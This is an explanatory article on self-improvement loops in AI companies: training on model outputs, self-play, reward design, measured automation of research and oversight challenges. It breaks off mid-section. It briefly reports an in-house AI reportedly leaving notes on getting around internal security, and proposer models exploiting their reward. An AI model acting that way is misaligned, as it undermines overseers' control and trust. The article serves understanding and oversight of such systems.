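# Self-improvement loops inside AI companies: how models train on their own outputs, what degrades, and how people can oversee it

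## What is a self-improvement loop inside an AI company?

A self-improvement loop is a process in which an AI model helps produce the next version of itself. The model might write the examples that its successor learns from, grade those examples, or write the software that runs the training. Its conversations with customers might also become training material. An *internal loop* is a loop inside one organisation, and a *round* is one pass through it: generate, select, train, then release or reuse.

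People disagree about how much of this deserves to be called "recursive self-improvement". They disagree less about how it works, and most of the debate is hard to follow without understanding that.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every *token* (a word or word fragment) that could come next. The probabilities depend on numbers called *weights*, and commercial models have billions or more of them. Training changes the weights, which nobody sets by hand. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes AI as grown more than designed, and as roughly what results when computers repeat one simple optimisation step an enormous number of times.

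In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model works through a huge body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, and makes it. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question and may just as well add more questions.

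*Fine-tuning* applies the same kind of step to a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes several attempts at a task without being shown a good answer. Each attempt receives a score (the *reward*), and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from people who compare answers, a method that Pachocki calls key to training early AI assistants, or from a computer that checks, for example, whether code passes its tests. Companies have used reinforcement learning to get models to reason in writing before they answer. This written reasoning is called the *chain of thought*.

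An *agent* is a model inside a program that lets it act. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line and a search engine. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the job ends. Agents matter here because building a language model is mostly computer work, so an agent can do some of it.

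### One round, step by step

Suppose a company owns 10,000 programming exercises, each with automatic tests. (The numbers are invented.) Version 1 of its model writes eight solutions to every exercise, or 80,000 in total. The company runs the tests, keeps the 30,000 solutions that pass, and fine-tunes the model on them to produce version 2. Version 2 attempts the same exercises plus some harder ones and solves a few that version 1 never could, which gives the company a different batch of solutions for training version 3.

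Reinforcement learning repeats this cycle thousands of times within a single training run. Each time, the model generates a small batch of outputs, receives scores for them and is updated slightly, and the company sees only the final model.

Most of the improvement comes from the selection step. If the company had trained version 2 on all 80,000 programs, including the incorrect ones, it would have learned mainly to imitate version 1. The tests in the example are an *external check*, because their standard does not depend on the model in training. Many tasks have no such check. A program cannot test whether an essay's advice is wise, for example, so a company may use the same model, or a closely related one, to grade the essays, which is *self-judging*. Whatever the selector accepts, including mistakes, becomes part of the starting point for the next round. The best-known failure is *model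 collapse*, in which models that train on earlier models' data progressively lose variety and accuracy.

### Self-training, user feedback and automated research

The programming exercises are a *self-training loop*, in which a model's weights change in response to data that the model, or an earlier version of it, generated. Companies use such loops to shape how models behave as well as what they can do. In one standard method that Pachocki describes, the model acts, a grader (usually another AI) assesses whether the actions fit a "spec" or "constitution" that people have written, and training rewards the actions that do.

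In a *user-feedback loop*, the company trains the model on its conversations with users and their reactions. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers, and in April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to its GPT-4o model partly on those ratings. The selectors here are the users, who often can't tell whether an answer they liked was true.

In an *automated research loop*, the model writes the code, runs the experiments or chooses the methods that produce its successor. Its text need not enter the training data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a miniature version that the company uses as a test. At each release, staff give the new Claude model code that trains a small AI system and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code.

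When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it claimed that the model had helped to engineer itself, according to FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026). OpenAI has also used a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to speed up the low-level routines that run its products and to improve a smaller model that helps larger ones produce text faster. The newsletter Turing Post reasonably describes these as useful contributions to AI development that fall well short of a system that develops successive generations alone.

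A full research cycle involves much more than writing code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists designing an improvement, writing evaluations for it, building the infrastructure to test it at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merging the successful ideas into a main training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay all the others.

One company can run all three loops at once, and a firm that sells a coding agent has good reason to. It trains the agent by reinforcement learning on exercises. It may also record which suggestions customers accept and train on those. Its own engineers use the agent to write the software for the next training run. Anthropic reports that its Claude models write most of the code the company merges, automatically review proposed changes before they are merged, and judge whether coding sessions succeeded.

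All the loops affect the same set of weights, which makes faults hard to trace. If the next version is more flattering or more careless than the last, the cause might be customers' ratings, a lenient grader, or a bug in training code that an earlier version wrote.

### Improvement without new weights

A company can also improve an agent without changing its weights. It can let the agent keep notes from one job to the next, give it a new tool, or rewrite the program that surrounds the model. The agent can make some of these changes itself.

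New weights require a training run, can affect everything the model does, and consist of numbers that no one can read as instructions. A new note or line of code takes effect immediately, but it is safer in one way, because a person can read it and delete it. New weights, however, usually arrive as a distinct version, which gives the company an obvious time to test them, whereas notes can accumulate gradually with no obvious time for a test.

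*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), a July article in Der Spiegel, relays a Reuters story, based on several unnamed sources, that OpenAI staff had found notes an in-house AI had left in the company's systems. The notes reportedly described how future versions could get around internal security measures. If the story is right, one version had left information for another with no training involved.

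The boundary also isn't strict. When a new tool helps an agent do better work, the company can train the model on records of that work, which builds the improvement into the weights.

### From I. J. Good's argument to the definitions of 2026

The idea dates back to the 1950s. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and might take control, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments. The version people now usually cite comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing. Good sketched it in 1959 and published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

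Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. He argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Retellings often drop this condition, though Gizmodo includes it.

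The weak point in Good's argument is that its premises imply each machine improves on the last but leave open by how much. Suppose the first successor gains 10 points on some scale of ability and every later gain is half the one before. The improvements never stop, but the total gain never passes 20 points. If the gains hold steady or grow, there is no such ceiling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", recast Good's argument as a question about how much a mind gains by using its thinking to improve how it thinks. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet expect these gains to shrink. Others doubt that a shortage of thinking is what limits progress. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article from June 2026, the start-up founder Matthew Barnett points to bottlenecks in data and computing power.

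For decades nobody had a practical way to start building self-improving AI. More than 20 years ago the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would change its own code whenever it could prove mathematically that the change would make it more intelligent. Schlak notes that such proofs are extremely hard to construct. Language models made a less rigorous method possible, in which they write the code, run it and test whether the result is better. In a June 2025 blog post that Fortune (2025) covered, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called researchers' use of AI tools "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

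A year later, the two companies most associated with the phrase used it differently. Anthropic reserved it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and said no such system existed yet. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems, because its definition required only that AI speed up AI development. In September, OpenAI separated the two senses, writing that it did not yet know how to get safely to "full RSI".

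These definitions are very different. In the Associated Press' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, observes that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Recursive self-improvement has therefore been happening for years by the loose definition, but nobody has achieved it by the strict one. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to, which is a fair question because the process still depends on many engineers. The strict definition is the better one to use: recursive self-improvement occurs when an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human involvement, and the successor does the same.

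### Partial loops, and what people do in them

Everything short of that is a partial loop, and partial loops vary widely. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI tools first speed up researchers' work, then handle whole sub-tasks while people keep the overall direction, and finally carry out complete research cycles alone. The interviewers approached 182 people, many because they had published on the subject, so the sample leans towards people who already take it seriously. The agreement is therefore better evidence of how insiders picture the path than of whether anyone will reach the end of it.

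Two human jobs have proved hardest to hand over to AI. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Schlak that people still decide which part of a system the AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. Yang considers judgment the real gap, because a loop may stall after one round if the AI cannot distinguish good work from bad. OpenAI similarly says that its staff choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

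As long as people hold those jobs, they also limit the speed, a principle engineers know as Amdahl's law. If human decisions take up a tenth of a project's time, the project can go at most ten times faster, even if AI cuts the rest to nothing. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the new bottleneck. One professor in the interviews by Field and colleagues expected companies to respond by trying to remove the humans "by all means". Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI &amp; Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that developers should instead build AI specifically to do research with people, which they consider both safer and easier to achieve than autonomy.

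However, having a person in the loop achieves little by itself. If the person who approves each new version can't examine it, the loop is only nominally partial.

Partial and full loops both raise three safety questions. The first is whether quality holds from round to round. Pachocki concedes that current methods generally improve what is easy to measure faster than what is hard to measure, so scores could rise while something unmeasured gets worse. The second is whether the models keep behaving well. Anthropic raises the possibility that the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound as they build their successors. The third is whether people can still check the system. OpenAI expects that more capable models can become harder to monitor, and each round replaces the version that people have just finished testing.

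## How can a model learn anything from its own outputs?

A model that trains on its own outputs without selecting among them learns nothing on average. Each sampled answer nudges the weights towards giving that answer more often. But the model samples answers in proportion to the probabilities it already assigns them, so over many samples the nudges cancel. (In symbols, the gradient of log p(y), averaged over answers y drawn from p, is zero.) In a finite batch they cancel only roughly, leaving noise that can build up over rounds of training and is one cause of model collapse.

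A more general result from information theory, the data processing inequality, is that processing data can't increase the information it holds about its source. Text generated from a model's weights therefore can't hold more information about the world than the weights do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a paradox, because practice seems to contradict it. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength starting from only the rules of each game, with no human games to learn from. The rules are short, but the trained network is large and has clearly learned something.

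Finzi and colleagues argue that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The rules of chess already fix the best move in every position, so such an observer would learn nothing from watching games. A real computer doesn't have the best move until something calculates it. Finzi and colleagues define *epiplexity* as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, and show that computation can increase it.

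A model can learn from its own outputs if another step improves the data before training. An external check can mark some outputs as wrong. Extra computation can find a better answer than the model's first guess. Or the model can act on an environment, such as a program interpreter or a collection of documents, and record the results.

A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit of information on average. It provides 0.88 bits if the model solves the problem 30% of the time, and none if the model always or never solves it. Problems of medium difficulty are therefore the most useful, which explains much of how the methods below work.

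### Generate, filter and fine-tune

The simplest loop is STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It needs a pretrained model, a set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples of reasoning.

1. Show the model the worked examples and have it write reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. Keep the reasoning that ended in the right answer.
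3. For each failed question, reveal the answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Keep what succeeds, and delete the hint from the record.
4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept, then go back to step 1 with the new model.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (weights). On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% when it was only shown worked examples, 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers, and 72.5% after STaR. A fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored about the same (73.0%). On grade-school maths problems, STaR also beat ordinary fine-tuning, but the scores were low (10.7% against 5.8%).

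The paper reports that the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because a failed attempt contributes nothing to training. The hints in step 3 partly fix this, but they added only 0.6 points on the maths problems. The filter also checks only the final answer, so some bad reasoning gets through. With five options, a guess is right about 20% of the time. When the researchers sampled more varied attempts to collect more successes, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. The starting model must also have some ability already. The loop failed to get going with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic.

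### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can use the failures that STaR discards. In a common version, the model writes eight answers to a problem, and a program scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Some versions also rescale these numbers. Training adjusts the model's weights in proportion to them, making the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) examines this situation. Adding easier problems can help a model get past it.

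*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, became the standard reference for this method. Its first model, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards only for correct answers and correct format. It reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For the released model, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on a few thousand readable examples and then ran reinforcement learning. Next, in a step much like STaR's, it had the model generate many answers and fine-tuned on the best. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, puts that collection at about 800,000 samples, including some that didn't involve reasoning. DeepSeek then ran a last stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

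Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Its accuracy per try rose from 71.1% to 84.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, and from 10.0% to 19.3% on the much harder AIME, an American contest for strong school students.

### Models that set their own problems

Both methods need problems, which people usually write. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes the problems and solves them. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input for it. The system runs the program in Python, discards it if it crashes or gives different results on two runs, and otherwise records the output. As solver, the model then sees part of this record and must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

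The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward is zero if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise one minus the solver's success rate, so a task solved on one try in eight gives the proposer a reward of 0.875. This encourages the proposer to write tasks that are hard for the solver but not impossible.

The only starting example was a program that returns its input unchanged. From there, a 7-billion-parameter coding model went from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and maths tests. Its maths score alone rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. "Zero data" is a slightly generous description, since the base model had already read an enormous amount of human code and mathematics. (One version also produced some alarming chains of thought, which is a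 separate matter.)

Long self-play runs, in which a proposer writes problems for a solver to practice on, tend to stall. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that the proposer learns to exploit its reward by writing problems that are hard only because they are convoluted, which don't help the solver improve. The problems are theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The researchers added a guide, a copy of the same model that scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to a target problem the solver hasn't yet solved. Without the guide, more than 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". With the guide, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of 3,323 theorems after 200 rounds than a 671-billion-parameter model solved with four tries at each.

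This is probably the strongest result of its type, but the comparison is uneven because the small model had about 1,600 tries at each theorem and trained on its successes along the way. The model also did not improve entirely on its own. During a long trial run, the researchers read generated problems, noted the flaws, and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise them.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason for the plateaus. The model uses the same weights to propose, solve and check tasks. This process can make what is latent in those weights easier to learn, but a model with a fixed size and computing budget eventually runs out of material it can still use. The paper concludes that a lasting loop has to grow the model's capacity and seek information from outside. *Recursive Self-Improvement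 in AI* (2026), a survey, describes collapse as the default unless there are controls on what enters the training data and the reward is tied to reality.

### Turning slow reasoning into fast answers

A model can also improve by learning to do quickly what it can already do slowly. In AlphaZero, the network suggests moves. A search program looks ahead from them and usually finds a better one. Training teaches the network to predict the search's choice, so the next search starts from better suggestions. *STaR* traces its design to this idea, known as *expert iteration*, in which a fast apprentice imitates a slow expert and the improved apprentice becomes the basis for a new expert.

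With a language model, the slow expert can be a long chain of thought or a vote over many attempts. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its tries and each wrong answer in at most 10%. A vote over 100 tries will almost always pick the right answer, and the company can train the model to give it at once. But if one mistake turns up in half the tries, the vote picks the mistake, and training makes it more common. Extra computation helps only where the slow process is better than the fast one, and without an external check the company has only the model's own outputs to judge by.

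Zhang and colleagues tested how much extra computation could improve a model's answers without further training. They used a sampling method that favours whole answers to which the model already gives high probability. It raised three models' scores on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points. It brought no consistent gain on AIME, perhaps because a model's most probable answer to a hard problem is often wrong.

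### A worked example, and why gains slow down

If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems on any one attempt and tries each problem four times, it produces 4,000 attempts, of which about 1,200 are correct. The chance that all four attempts at a problem fail is 0.7⁴, or 0.24, so about 760 problems have at least one correct attempt and 240 have none. About 410 problems have exactly one correct attempt, 265 have two, and 84 have three or four.

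The company then trains the model on the 1,200 correct samples. With unlimited samples and perfect imitation, every correct solution would become 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely on these problems, and wrong ones would disappear. Real training only partly achieves this. The company wants the habits behind the correct solutions, such as checking a sign or trying a small case first, to carry over to problems outside the set, including the 240 with no correct sample.

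The assumption that every problem has the same 30% success rate matters. If the model always solved 300 of the problems and never solved the other 700, it would still produce 1,200 correct samples, but it would learn almost nothing from them.

Training pushes a problem set towards that second case. Suppose that after some rounds the model solves 600 of the problems 95% of the time, 200 still 30% of the time, and the last 200 once in 1,000 tries. Four tries at each problem now give about 2,280 correct samples from the easy group, 240 from the middle group and roughly one from the hard group, so nine-tenths of the training data repeats what the model can already do. Reinforcement learning needs a mixture of right and wrong answers to the same problem. About 750 problems gave such a mixture in the first round, and only about 260 do now.

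*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems 20 times. Problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight tries grew from 16.0% to 64.3% of the training weight. Accuracy on new problems levelled off at about 72% after the fifth pass, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising.

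A company can skip the solved problems, run more tries at the hard ones, find new problems, or build harder problems out of easy ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on chains of two problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. Running more tries is the expensive option, because a problem solved once in 1,000 tries takes about 300 times as many tries per success as one solved 30% of the time.

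### New ability, or the same ability made reliable?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Much of the argument depends on *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. In the worked example, pass@1 is 30% and pass@4 is 76%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. With one try per problem, the trained models solved more than the *base models*, which hadn't had reinforcement learning. But the base models caught up and then passed them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain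 this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that training had narrowed what the model could solve. Imitating a stronger teacher model did widen it, but the new information then comes from the teacher. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result. One model got 29 problems right only after training, but its base model solved all of them within 64 tries. The paper also found that longer training adds a modest real gain.

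Chen and colleagues accept these numbers but dispute the conclusion drawn from them. They found that the trained model could solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times, but pass@256 still fell because the trained model failed on a larger number that the base model had solved. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. This is good evidence that the narrowing comes from the choice of training problems rather than the method itself. It is weaker evidence that the model gained new abilities, because a base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

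Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute the narrowing to an earlier stage, fine-tuning on worked solutions. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at various points. When applied directly to the base model, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school maths. Pass@32 fell only when reinforcement learning came after the fine-tuning. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also started from base models in their maths experiments and still saw the narrowing. However, Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 tries, and the base model may overtake the trained one only with more.

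Experiments have given conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine two operations that it can do separately but has never done one after the other. One team found that it could, while *Select and Improve* (2026) found no improvement unless the model had already seen some combined examples. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, convincingly reconciles these results. Qu taught three small models two simple operations on strings of digits until they performed each almost perfectly. None of them solved any of 150 test problems that mixed the two, even with 64 tries each. After reinforcement learning, two of the models still scored zero and the third scored 48%. The third model improved because it could already solve a few of the practice problems before training (6 of 2,000, according to the training logs). When Qu gave one of the failed models 100 combined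 examples first, it started at 6% and reinforcement learning raised its score to 45%.

So this training works only if the model occasionally succeeds, though very rare successes can be enough. Both camps can cite that result as support, and an experiment by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with it. They let a base model write an answer but substituted the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME. The base model could evidently write most of a good solution but got a small number of decisions wrong along the way.

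Qu's results suggest that one round of a loop can make new problems solvable in the next, since a combination that has become reliable can serve as a part in a longer one. However, *OMEGA* (2025) found that accuracy stayed near zero in most cases where a maths problem called for a different kind of strategy from those in training. All of these experiments used fairly small models, and most used short training runs, so they are better evidence of the mechanism than of how far the largest companies can take it.

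### Why mathematics and code suit these loops

Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of which model wrote it or how confident the text sounds. Running a program's tests takes seconds and costs almost nothing, so a company can do it millions of times. New problems are easy to generate, and checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one, so a weak checker can train a strong solver. Liu and colleagues note that this gap in difficulty varies by field. It is large in mathematics, very small in grammar correction, and may reverse in health care, where good advice may be harder to recognise than to give.

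Answers are harder to check in matters of judgment, taste and ethics. It may take years to learn whether business advice was sound, and even then one outcome proves little. Judging a novel depends on readers' reactions, which are slow and expensive to collect and vary from reader to reader. Thoughtful people disagree about ethical questions, so there is no answer key to check against. A company can use a model as the judge, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* observes that the judge's competence then limits the reward. A November 2026 survey, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, still lists among its research directions self-play on tasks that no program can verify.

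The work a program can check only roughly follows the divide between science and the humanities. A program can check the dates in a history essay, while passing tests may not show whether code is secure or maintainable. Practice in one area can also improve skill in another to some extent, as when Absolute Zero's practice on code improved its mathematics. But mathematics and code both have right answers, and none of these experiments tested whether practice on either improves a model's moral judgment.

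## How far have companies closed the loop?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have closed the loop. In 2026, both published figures on how much of their research their own models do, and the figures rose quickly, especially for work that a program can check. But the companies chose what to count, and they often used a model to count it.

### Code, speed and judgment at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. The 80% counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic's software could trace to Claude. The company's leaders have also said 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. Neither figure shows who had the ideas, since a line of routine test code counts as much as a line that changes how a model learns.

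The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

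The speed test, in which each new Claude rewrites code that trains a small AI system, gives a cleaner comparison. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result doesn't show that Anthropic now trains its real models 52 times faster. The models can still be compared with each other because they all started from the same code.

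Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment. It reviewed real sessions in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments where the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each one for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

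The researcher had made a misstep at every one of those moments, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, which suggests that the judge wasn't simply biased toward Claude. However, a researcher in the middle of a session doesn't know which kind of moment it is. If the two kinds were equally common (a hypothetical split), the model's suggestion would win about 42% of the time.

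### What it means to "lead" 26% of research

In September, Anthropic released a broader measure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research and development the models perform, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It reports that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. According to the Associated Press, this means that a person gives Claude a general instruction and Claude does most of the task from start to finish, under human supervision.

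Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. These ratings use a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. "Leads" is level 4, and full autonomy is level 5. To apply the scale, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the ratings.

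The rise is more convincing than the level, because Claude was rating Claude and the line between collaborating and leading depends on how much steering counts as supervision. The measure also gives little information about which tasks matter most. A company could hand three-quarters of its tasks to AI and still depend on people for the few decisions that determine whether the next model is any good.

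### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

OpenAI published its own account on September 6. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices customers pay. These figures measure use, so an agent that works on a bug all night adds the same amount to the 3.1 whether or not it fixes the bug.

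OpenAI also said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September, meaning a system that can carry out clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. According to the same account, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

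Each active experimenter at OpenAI ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot, and it's unclear from these figures how much of the increase came from that growth.

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists two thresholds of concern, one for automating machine-learning research and one for accelerating it, and marks both as "not reached", according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Outsiders can't tell from this how close the model came to either threshold. Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's Grok models, the Associated Press reports.

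The Chinese company MiniMax said when it released its M2.7 model in March 2026 that the model could handle 30% to 50% of the workflow of the company's reinforcement-learning researchers. It also said that M2.7 had revised the program around a model over more than 100 unattended rounds, for a 30% gain on MiniMax's own tests. That gain came without changing the model's weights.

### Training on older models' outputs

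Companies have disclosed much less about the self-training loop. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that the company had used earlier models to create a synthetic curriculum for the new one, and that this foreshadowed a recursive loop between generations. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train Luna, a smaller model, and had saved researchers several weeks. (Post-training is everything after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.) The 81-page system card, the document in which OpenAI describes the model and its safety testing, leaves this out, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

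DeepSeek's figure of about 800,000 samples for R1 is unusually specific. None of Anthropic's three measurements covers the share of training data that models wrote, and OpenAI's September account doesn't give that share either. Outsiders therefore can't work out how many rounds of model-written data went into Claude or GPT, or how strictly the companies filtered it.

### An outside estimate of the speed-up

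The best evidence on whether this activity makes models improve faster comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

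The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' benchmark results on a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

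Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Taken literally, that would mean AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power spent on training doesn't explain the change. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where the loops described earlier work best, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

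Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusion but can't follow most of the reasoning. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. About two is a reasonable best guess, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

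Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version of the same report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The difference matters because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

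### Agents as alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic demonstrated a nearly complete research cycle on a problem from alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The experiment had a floor, which was the weak supervisor's own performance, and a ceiling, which was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap between them that a training method recovered:

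(result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

With an invented floor of 60% and ceiling of 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

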